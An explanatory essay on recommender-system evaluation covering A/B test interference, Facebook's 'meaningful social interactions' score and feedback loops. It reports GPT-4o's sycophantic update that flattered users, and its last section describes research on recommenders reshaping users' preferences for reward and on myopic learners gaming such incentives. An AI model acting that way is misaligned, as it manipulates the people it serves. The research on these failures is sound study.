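On the second measure, the normal test would have led the platform to launch the worse algorithm.

Separate markets are expensive, so the researchers developed a correction for the normal test. They model the probability that the platform shows each candidate video:

P(video k) = e^(score of k) ÷ Σ e^(score), summed over all the candidates

If two videos are equally good, adding 0.24 to the score of one gives it a 56% chance of being chosen over the other. If both scores rise by 0.24, each video's chance is 50% again. The method estimates these scores from the test, calculates what would happen if the new algorithm applied to every video or to none, and combines the result with predictions of how viewers respond. Its estimates agreed with the separate markets on all three measures. But it assumes that creators keep making the same videos, so it could not have detected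 the publishers' response in the news example. Eight days would also be too short for such a response to appear in the separate markets.

### Training data that both groups share

In an A/B test, the old and new rankers often learn from the same log. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for effects of this sharing in a test that assigned whole countries to one ranker or the other on a large recommender system. The new ranker promoted newer items. People in countries that kept the old ranker also watched or read newer items than before, and the change was larger in countries whose tastes overlapped more with those of countries using the new ranker. The researchers think the old ranker had learned from the new one's users which recent items were popular. Their evidence is a correlation between countries,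 and countries with similar tastes may follow the same trends for other reasons.

Shared data can make the wrong ranker win. Suppose ranker A always shows whichever of two items, P and Q, has the higher click rate so far. Ranker B does the same 90% of the time and otherwise picks an item at random. By bad luck, the first few users who see Q ignore it.

On its own, A never shows Q again and gets 20 clicks per 100 users. B still shows Q in some of its random picks, collects data showing that half of users click it, and settles at 48.5 clicks. In an A/B test with a shared log, A also gets the data from B's random picks. It then shows Q every time and gets 50 clicks, narrowly beating B. If the team launches A for everyone, A will still have the data on Q, but B will no longer be running to retry the next new item that A drops.

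Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a general version of this result. They measure regret, the reward a ranker loses by not always showing the best item. When a ranker like A runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations. When it shares data with a ranker that explores well, its regret stops growing, so A looks better even though it would do worse alone. But if a ranker is worse because it explores too much, sharing data does not change which one wins.

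They also suggest watching overall results as the test's apparent winner reaches more users, since teams usually launch a new ranker gradually. If results get worse as its share of users grows, the test may have picked the wrong ranker. The support for this check is theoretical, and on a live site a seasonal decline could look the same.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that trains its recommender on data from all users. It treats the measured effects as lower bounds, because shared training would pull the control group towards the new policy. This is reasonable if the control group moves in the same direction as the treatment group but less far, but it would be wrong for rankers A and B, where sharing data reverses the result.

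Brennan and colleagues used a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items to compare three ways of separating the groups. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated the acceptance rate of a ranker's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three designs reduced the bias in the comparison, but each has a drawback. The table also includes a fourth design, which they did not simulate.

| Design | Main cost |
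|---|---|
| Train each ranker only on its own group's data | Each ranker learns from less data, which may harm one more than the other |
| Split both users and items | Each ranker also has fewer items to recommend |
| Assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries | Estimates are less precise, and some data still crosses between clusters |
| Switch all users back and forth between rankers | One period affects the next, and demand changes over time |

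In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, splitting both users and items reduced the bias most, and assigning clusters reduced it least. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared log but weighting each record by how likely it is to have come from each group. This uses all the data, but the team has to estimate those probabilities, which Brennan and colleagues think may be difficult in practice.

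Separate training data would expose ranker A's dependence on B. It would not help with the news app, where the publishers are still shared.

### Measuring something other than engagement

A live test can also mislead within days and without any interference. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said on 2 May that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model. The company had some warning, because some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed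 had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. People may well approve of an answer that flatters them, so a test of whether they liked the model was poorly suited to catching the problem.

One way recommender companies look beyond short-term engagement is to keep a holdout group on an old version of the product for months or years while everyone else gets the new features. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that this measures the combined effect of many changes over a long period. Cunningham and colleagues say that teams typically use such comparisons for 6- to 12-month goals. Facebook's two-year holdout showed an eventual benefit from its quality penalties that had not appeared in the one-month result.

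Holdout groups solve the problem of short tests, but interference can still bias the comparison because holdout users share creators with everyone else. If the news app launched its new ranker but kept 1% of users on the old one, the holdout group would read for about 17 minutes and everyone else for about 18. The team would conclude that the new ranker had added a minute, even though both groups were reading less than the original 20 minutes.

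Another approach is to predict the long-term outcome from short-term measurements, as Google did with ad quality. This carries the same risk as the surrogacy assumption, which led to the wrong choice of system for P and Q. Platforms that want to know which types of engagement improve retention face a similar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments can test only a few combinations of ranking weights, while ordinary usage data cannot reliably separate the effect of a post from differences between users.

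Platforms can also score the quality of each item, as YouTube does for borderline videos. Many workshop participants had found that low-quality items tend to get more engagement. However, a ranker that penalises low-quality items can produce this correlation by itself, because it shows them only when their predicted engagement is very high. Among the items people see, low quality will then go with high engagement even if the two are unrelated in the full collection. The long-running tests at Facebook and YouTube are better evidence because they changed the penalties and measured the effects.

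Five of the seven platforms at the workshop surveyed people about individual items, for example asking whether a post was worth their time. Several platforms predict the missing answers with a model, as YouTube does. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can be useful over many recommendations. In a 15-day test at Facebook, using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

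Surveys do not always have this effect. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as informative or worth their time. Platforms also try different wordings of a question and sometimes choose the one whose answers best match their own quality scores, so a survey may reflect the company's judgement as well as the user's. Broader questions, such as whether people are satisfied with the product, are closer to what a company says it wants, but most ranking changes move the answers too little for a test to detect.

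### Retentive Relevance

The workshop participants knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. A Meta team has since published some in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Immediately after recommending a video, the team asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day.

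| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other known details | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| The same, plus the answer about returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |

Answers to the question about returning clearly improved the predictions, while answers to the "worth your time" question did not. This does not show that the video caused people to return. Someone who already planned to open the app tomorrow might say so after almost any video, and their past behaviour would not fully reveal that plan.

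To use the survey for ranking, the team trained a model to predict the probability p that a person would give a positive answer about a video. It then adjusted the video's existing score:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty
- otherwise, leave the score unchanged

The team set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the model's negative predictions would be correct, which means many demoted videos are ones people would have liked to see more of. The model also relies heavily on past behaviour and predicted engagement, so it may miss much of the information that Bakhshi and colleagues found in survey answers but not in engagement. The improvement in the table comes from using people's actual answers, so it does not show how well the ranking model works.

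In a 14-day A/B test, the survey-based ranking raised sessions per user by 0.030% (plus or minus 0.026), an interval that only just excludes zero. The fall in complaints was much clearer, with reports of content down 1.36% and "not interested" responses down 2.6%. The ranking therefore reduced unwanted recommendations with no sign of fewer visits, which is useful even if the effect on retention is tiny.

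Two weeks is too short to tell whether the gain in sessions would last, given what happened with Facebook's notifications. The survey asks only whether people expect to return, and a satisfied viewer of flat-earth videos or someone who stays up too late watching could truthfully answer "very likely".

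## 2018 to 2021: Facebook's score for "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the app, is the best-documented case of publishers adapting to a new ranker. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change that January in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The feed already considered how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. It would now also favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively consuming media on Facebook was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

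The company also had a motive it publicised less, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz found this in internal documents and reported it in a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been posting less of their own writing and photos for years. Staff never fully explained the decline, but concluded that professionally made content, such as video, was probably part of the cause. The two motives did not necessarily conflict. In a training video, one employee spoke of an ethical duty to users and then added that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

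### The leaked documents

Most of the evidence from inside Facebook comes from the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, describes how a committee of outside experts reviewed and redacted the documents for publication.

The documents are good evidence of what staff measured, believed and told their managers at the time, but weaker evidence that the staff were right, since many mention a result without the data behind it. They are also one former employee's collection, not the company's full files. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin left parts one and three of a series on the new metric out of *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* because those parts contained sensitive information. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Time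 that old working documents do not reflect the solutions the company introduced later.

### Points for likes and comments

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 on how staff had chosen the metric's weights in little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared.

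Staff also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people wrote as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which was the business problem Facebook was trying to solve. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

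Press accounts of the weights differ. Metz takes her figures from the December 2017 note, which listed them as final for the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz cite an internal point system, and CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* cites an unnamed document.

| Action | Metz | Hagey and Horwitz | CBS News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
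| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 5 for a reply, 30 for an RSVP | 15 |
| Comment | 30 if "significant" | 30 if "significant" | 15, or 30 with a photo, video or link |

In the December note, a comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. The accounts may describe different versions of the formula, because Facebook tested several before launch and revised it repeatedly afterwards. In all three accounts, a reaction has five times the weight of a like, and a substantial comment has much more weight than either.

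Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were. The December note gives 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers:

MSI of a post = Σ points(action) × closeness, summed over all interactions with the post

Take two invented posts, scored with the December weights and a closeness of 1:

| | Friend's wedding photo | Article attacking a political party |
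|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
| Reactions | 10 "love" | 40 "angry" |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 5 | 20 |
| Total interactions | 115 | 100 |
| MSI | 300 | 920 |

The article gets fewer interactions but three times the score. Its 20 comments account for 600 of its 920 points, and comments insulting the author would count as much as comments thanking him.

The closeness multiplier was a partial safeguard. If everyone responding to the article were a stranger, its score would fall to 276, just below the photo's. But if a user reshared the article and her friends argued with her about it, their comments counted as interactions between friends.

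According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised a Washington Post investigation, a Facebook employee had asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. The employee was guessing at the effect, but anyone could have raised the question from the formula alone, without a live test.

### Downstream MSI

The News Feed had to rank posts before anyone had responded to them, so it used predictions. One of these, downstream MSI, covered people other than the user whose feed it was ranking. It raised a post's position if the model expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. In simplified form:

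value of showing a post = expected points from this user + P(this user reshares) × expected points from those who see the reshare

Suppose a user has a 5% chance of writing a significant comment on the wedding photo and would not reshare it. The photo is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. She has a 1% chance of writing such a comment on the article and a 3% chance of resharing it, which together are worth 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 points. If only her own responses count, the photo ranks first. But if her friends' responses to a reshare of the article would be worth 50 points, the downstream term adds 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. The article then scores 1.95 and goes to the top of her feed, although she is more likely to respond to the photo.

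Facebook's researchers came to see this part of the formula as a particular problem because they had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. That December, an internal report found that users were twice as likely to see reshared posts as posts from pages they followed. Meta, as the company is now called, has since said that its ranking predictions include how likely a user's friends are to comment on a post if the user shares it.

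### What Facebook measured in 2018

Before the launch, Facebook tested MSI on some of its users at three different strengths. In further tests in August 2018, MSI reduced the time people spent on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. It also slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved "daily active people", the number who use Facebook on a given day. Hagey and Horwitz take these results from internal memos. But Metz describes a research note from November 2019 in which time in the News Feed rose during 2018, along with revenue and daily users. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time in the feed but less on the rest of the site, or if the comparisons covered different periods.

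In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily Android users in India. By the end of September they were using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2018 comparison with a holdout group, in which MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Both findings can be true. A decline in the quality of what publishers wrote would show up in the summer surveys, but interference would keep it from showing up in the holdout comparison.

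Facebook also measured well-being, the stated reason for the change. It surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference. By the end of 2018, Facebook therefore had evidence that MSI kept people commenting, but no evidence that it made them better off. If half of the people surveyed were in the holdout group, the survey should usually detect a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. A smaller holdout group would have made it less sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move such broad measures by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, so most changes, good or bad, would be expected to produce a null result.

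One internal memo did report that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances, which was the kind of benefit Zuckerberg had wanted. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the formula's emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

### BuzzFeed and the Polish party

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

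Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Facebook's staff checked his claim and reported in a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments. They found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't establish that Facebook's ranking was the cause, because a story about a scandal may attract both clicks and angry comments however a feed ranks it. Still, a publisher who tracked these figures would have had reason to provoke people.

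Some political parties said they had adapted their posts to the new score. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts were half positive and half negative before the change, and 80% negative after it. The team attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

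These are the parties' own estimates, and a party might prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. The Polish figure comes from a single team, and the researchers could not compare it with what would have happened in Poland without MSI ranking. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security company's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in 15 months. That period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could have caused the increase. Parties in several countries told much the same story, and the formula would reward what they described. Together, these two facts support the account more strongly than any one of the items above.

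An outside estimate suggests that the supply of posts may also have become more political. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and classified the posts from a sample of those sources between 2012 and 2023. They used the trend before January 2018 to project the political share of posts without the new ranking. The actual share was 15.5% higher than projected in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a 15.5% rise would take a share of 16% to about 18.5%.

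The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share must have risen because there were fewer posts on other subjects. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the ranking filtered out non-political posts. But their data cover what pages published, whether or not it appeared in anyone's feed. A better explanation may be that pages stopped publishing other material once it reached fewer people. The study also had no comparison group, and its four-year figure covers a period that includes the pandemic and the 2020 election.

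At the launch, an ordinary test on users could not have detected the publishers' response. By November 2018 Facebook had looked for this response and found signs of it, and from April 2019 its researchers had a written account of how parties were adapting. It was still unclear how large the effect was and what Facebook would do about it.

### The decision of April 2020

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, tested removing downstream MSI from the ranking of civic and health posts. Removing it reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. The published accounts give no figure for the reduction. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, describes the effects on misinformation as proven and links to another internal page for the details.

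According to the same note, the two categories were not enough because the model that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence, so those posts kept their downstream boost. Staff proposed a one-month experiment covering 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. For one group, Facebook would remove downstream MSI from the ranking of all content. For others, it would limit posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, or lower the ranking of posts at least two reshares from the original. Staff had already used the last measure in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that it reduced inflammatory content.

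In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the removal of downstream MSI. She wrote to colleagues afterwards, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She said he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition meant that Facebook would judge a correction to a suspect metric by its effect on that same metric. Suppose the change keeps the article out of people's feeds and 20 hostile comments are never written. MSI falls by 600 points, as it would if Facebook had lost 20 friendly ones. Zuckerberg had some reason for caution, because a broad change could have reduced both kinds, and the evidence from civic and health posts might not have applied to family news or hobbies. But he could not tell from a drop in MSI which kind Facebook was losing.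 The ranking team had also already concluded that MSI no longer increased visits, so it was not clear that a drop would hurt the business.

Haugen later told the US Senate that Zuckerberg had chosen not to remove downstream MSI, and Good Morning America reported that he had rejected options that included removing it in Myanmar. Hagey and Horwitz, however, name Myanmar among the countries where Facebook was already making changes. A company official quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review replied that Haugen had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, which is a reason to be careful with her account of Zuckerberg's thinking. This does not affect Stepanov's memo, although the memo is also a subordinate's report of what Zuckerberg said.

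Time reports that Zuckerberg approved several of the ideas that the integrity staff proposed that month, including demoting content for particular users based on their feedback. After hearing his views, staff gave lower priority to a plan to act against pages that built audiences by reposting material that had already gone viral. Such pages accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views, and staff expected that the plan would not reduce visits or likes. Stone told Time that researchers did pursue the idea and that initial results showed no significant impact.

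By then, the company knew about the side effects of downstream MSI and accepted them for most content, at least until a test showed that it could remove the feature without losing much MSI.

### Zero points for "angry"

Facebook was more willing to change the weight of the "angry" reaction. Its data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting this reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. CBS News reports that Facebook cut the weight from 5 points to 1.5, according to an internal memo of January 2020, and then to zero in September. Metz describes a staff post of 15 September about plans to make the second cut around 1 October and to add filters for deleted and single-character comments.

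Staff choosing between zero and half a point asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable". Public relations therefore played some part in the decision, though the research supported the same choice.

After the weight on angry reactions went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook was unaffected. The feared trade-off between engagement and quality did not appear in this case. The result does not directly apply to downstream MSI, a different part of the ranking. In the invented example, the article loses the 200 points from its angry reactions but keeps 720, still more than twice the photo's score, because nearly all its other points come from comments and reshares.

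Other corrections failed because they were too small. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### The company's replies

Facebook answered the Journal's report by denying that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, argued that political polarisation in the United States began to grow decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. It added that polarising posts and misinformation also circulate on messaging services that do not rank anything. The memo conceded that the ranking change made people more likely to see posts from, for example, an uncle with extreme views.

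These points count against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. Facebook's researchers claimed more narrowly that the ranking rewarded negative and sensational posts, and that publishers and political parties responded by making more of them. That could be true even in a country where polarisation is falling. Similarly, ranking could add to the spread of misinformation elsewhere even though misinformation is also present on WhatsApp. Outside researchers later tested how Facebook's feed affected users' attitudes during the 2020 election.

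Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw the ranking, offered a different defence. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he told the Journal, adding that the integrity team existed to find and reduce such problems. He was in effect admitting that people gamed the metric. His defence describes 2018 fairly but is less convincing for April 2020, when the integrity team had found a problem and proposed a fix, and the obstacle was that the fix might lower MSI.

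In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predictions of whether someone would comment on or share political content. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal description of the change, under which those two predictions no longer raised a civic post's rank at all. Iyer, a former Facebook researcher, writes that the company eventually reduced the effect of comments and shares for all content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

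## 2018 to 2022: models of feedback loops and changed preferences

Facebook's researchers could see publishers and political parties adapting to its ranking because their posts changed. Changes in users' own tastes are harder to see. Suppose that over a month, a user clicked six of the first ten cooking videos a site recommended to her and nine of the last ten. The recommender may have learned which cooking videos she likes, or the videos may have made her keener on cooking. The site can't tell which from her log alone, because it would need to know what she would click now if it had shown her something else that month.

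A long experiment, like Google's study of ads blindness, could help measure how recommenders change users' tastes. Some research from 2018 to 2022 used mathematical models and simulations instead. In a simulation, researchers can read each user's tastes directly and test the same user with a different recommender. But they also write the rules for how those tastes change, so the accuracy of each result depends on how realistic those rules are.

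### Retraining on the recommender's own data

Even people whose tastes never change can end up behaving more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users for whom each item has a fixed value. Users know about 98% of that value before they choose. In each round, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item they have not had before, the one with the highest:

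known value × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

The position term gives an item in tenth place a weight of about 0.16, so a user would choose a first-placed item worth 0.2 over a tenth-placed item worth 1. This is how a recommender can influence people who already know what they like. The researchers chose the exponent to approximate the measured effect of position on clicks, and report that other values gave the same results.

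They compared four common methods: recommending popular items, matching items' attributes to the user, recommending what friends chose, and matrix factorisation. They also ran a random recommender and an ideal one with access to every item's true value. In one version of the simulation, they trained each method once, after 50 rounds, and observed the results for another 50. In the other, they began training after ten rounds and retrained every round for the remaining 90, using a log that the method's own recommendations had helped to create.

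Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the one the method ranked as most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two users each chose ten items, six of them the same, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

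When the system was trained once, users became slightly too similar, but the effect faded. When it was retrained repeatedly, every method except random recommendation pushed the overlap between users above the ideal level, and the overlap kept growing with each cycle without a corresponding gain in the value users got. Users paired at random also became more alike, most of all when the system recommended popular items.

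The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop can harm people with minority tastes. But the lost value and the similarity may have the same cause. A method that represents someone's tastes badly will recommend items that suit them poorly and fill their list with other people's favourites, so making their choices more distinctive would not by itself make them better off.

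The loop also affects offline tests, because a log favours methods that resemble the one that helped create it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a dataset from a site that recommends films by finding patterns in many users' ratings. Similar methods will probably score well on it. In a preliminary trial, the researchers found that reweighting the log could both increase the value users got and reduce the excess similarity.

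Retraining changes behaviour in later simulations, but not always in the same way. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon shopping data and found that each person's purchases became more varied while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. Only some recommenders made users more similar to one another. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that individual variety fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested when the adoption rate was fixed. The two findings may be compatible, since comparing people who use a recommender more with people who use it less is different from following one group through many rounds of retraining.

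### When interest grows without limit

Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let them move. They write a user's interest in item a at time t as μₜ(a), which is positive for things the user likes and negative for things the user dislikes, and track how far all interests have moved from where they started:

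distance at time t = √ Σ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))², summed over all items

Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds every limit, even if it repeatedly falls back, and strongly degenerate if it grows without limit and does not fall back.

To separate the user's part from the recommender's, they first consider a single item that the system always shows. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy then requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. This requirement is so mild that a person whose interest nearly always returns to normal can still meet it, because in unlimited time a rare run of moves in one direction will carry that interest any distance from where it started. Weak degeneracy is therefore little guide to what happens in a year.

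Strong degeneracy also requires that each step be limited in size and that interest reinforce itself. Once interest is high enough, it must rise on average by at least some fixed amount per step, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by at least that amount.

In their simulation, the chance of a click is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises interest by δ and a recommendation without a click lowers it by δ, so on average:

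change in interest = δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

Take a user who is equally interested in cooking and cycling, with μ at 0.4 for each. The recommender knows her interests exactly and always shows the topic with the higher one. In the first round there is a tie, which it happens to break in favour of cooking. If δ is 1, far larger than in the simulation, a few rounds of average changes are enough to see the effect:

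| Round | Topic shown | Interest in cooking | Chance of clicking cooking | Chance of clicking cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Cooking | 0.60 | 65% | 60% |
| 3 | Cooking | 0.89 | 71% | 60% |
| 4 | Cooking | 1.30 | 79% | 60% |
| 5 | Cooking | 1.88 | 87% | 60% |
| 6 | Cooking | 2.61 | 93% | 60% |

If the tie had been broken in favor of cycling, she would have become a cycling enthusiast. Her actual log, if it began in round 6, would show a strong preference for cooking, and a model that predicted this preference would be correct. The recommender also made no errors, since in every round it showed a topic she was at least as likely to click as the other.

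If clicking instead satisfies her curiosity, δ is −1. After the first round her interest in cooking falls to 0.20, and the recommender switches to cycling. Her interest in cycling then falls to 0.20 as well, and the recommender alternates between the two topics while both interests shrink towards zero. In both cases the chance of a click on cooking in the first round is 60%, so the team cannot tell from that round's data how her interests will change.

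The sign of δ therefore decides the outcome. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random for each item, between −0.01 and 0.01. They state that interest diverges for every item, but their condition for strong degeneracy holds only for the half with a positive δ, because the average change points back towards zero when δ is negative.

They then compared recommenders that chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Apart from a recommender that picked items directly by δ, the one with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused the fastest drift. Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods that spend some recommendations on less familiar items, caused slower drift. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift, but interests still changed. In the example, random choice would show each topic about half the time, so interest in both would grow at about half the speed.

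Exploration can also speed up drift. Adding small random errors to the perfect recommender's estimates led it to items with a higher δ than those it usually recommended, and interest in these items grew quickly. Larger errors slowed the drift again.

Adding new items worked better, because the system then did not have to keep showing any one item forever. With random recommendations or UCB, drift stopped when the pool grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed a pool that grew in proportion to time, and the recommenders with perfect knowledge kept causing drift in every case. But an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, so adding thousands of cooking videos a day will not help if the user's interest is in cooking in general.

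### Incentives and side effects

The recommender in the cooking example changes the user as a side effect. It chooses the topic most likely to get a click in the current round, and her new enthusiasm affects only later rounds, so the recommender is not rewarded for causing it. A system does have an incentive to change its users when the change itself raises the score it is trained to maximise.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, so the system receives a reward of −100, but the video changes his preferences and each later one brings a reward of 100. If showing him no conspiracy videos brings a reward of 0, the plan is worse than that after one video, equal after two and better by 100 after three.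 Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, can find such a plan. A myopic recommender, trained only on the user's next response, would not show the first video because its immediate reward is −100.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that myopia, a seemingly easy safeguard, can fail. They define "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, such as its users' tastes. An incentive to cause such a change is "present" if the change would improve the system's performance, and "hidden" if the training method would not lead the system to act on it. Myopic training is meant to hide the incentive, but it does not remove the potential performance gain, which another part of the process could still exploit.

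They built a small test to check for this. In each round, a learner either defects or cooperates, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is the unwanted behaviour, despite its name, because it corresponds to giving up a click today to make the user easier to please tomorrow. A myopic learner should defect, so one that mostly cooperates fails the test.

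Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to cooperate most of the time collects more reward than the others, so the selection step copies it, even though each learner's own training optimizes only the current round's reward. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection.

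Selection can favor cooperation even if it uses rewards from only one round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward already includes the benefit. The same correlation distorted the value estimates of a myopic learner trained without selection. This learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Because the learner usually repeated its previous action, the reward was mostly −0.5 when it defected and 0 when it cooperated. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

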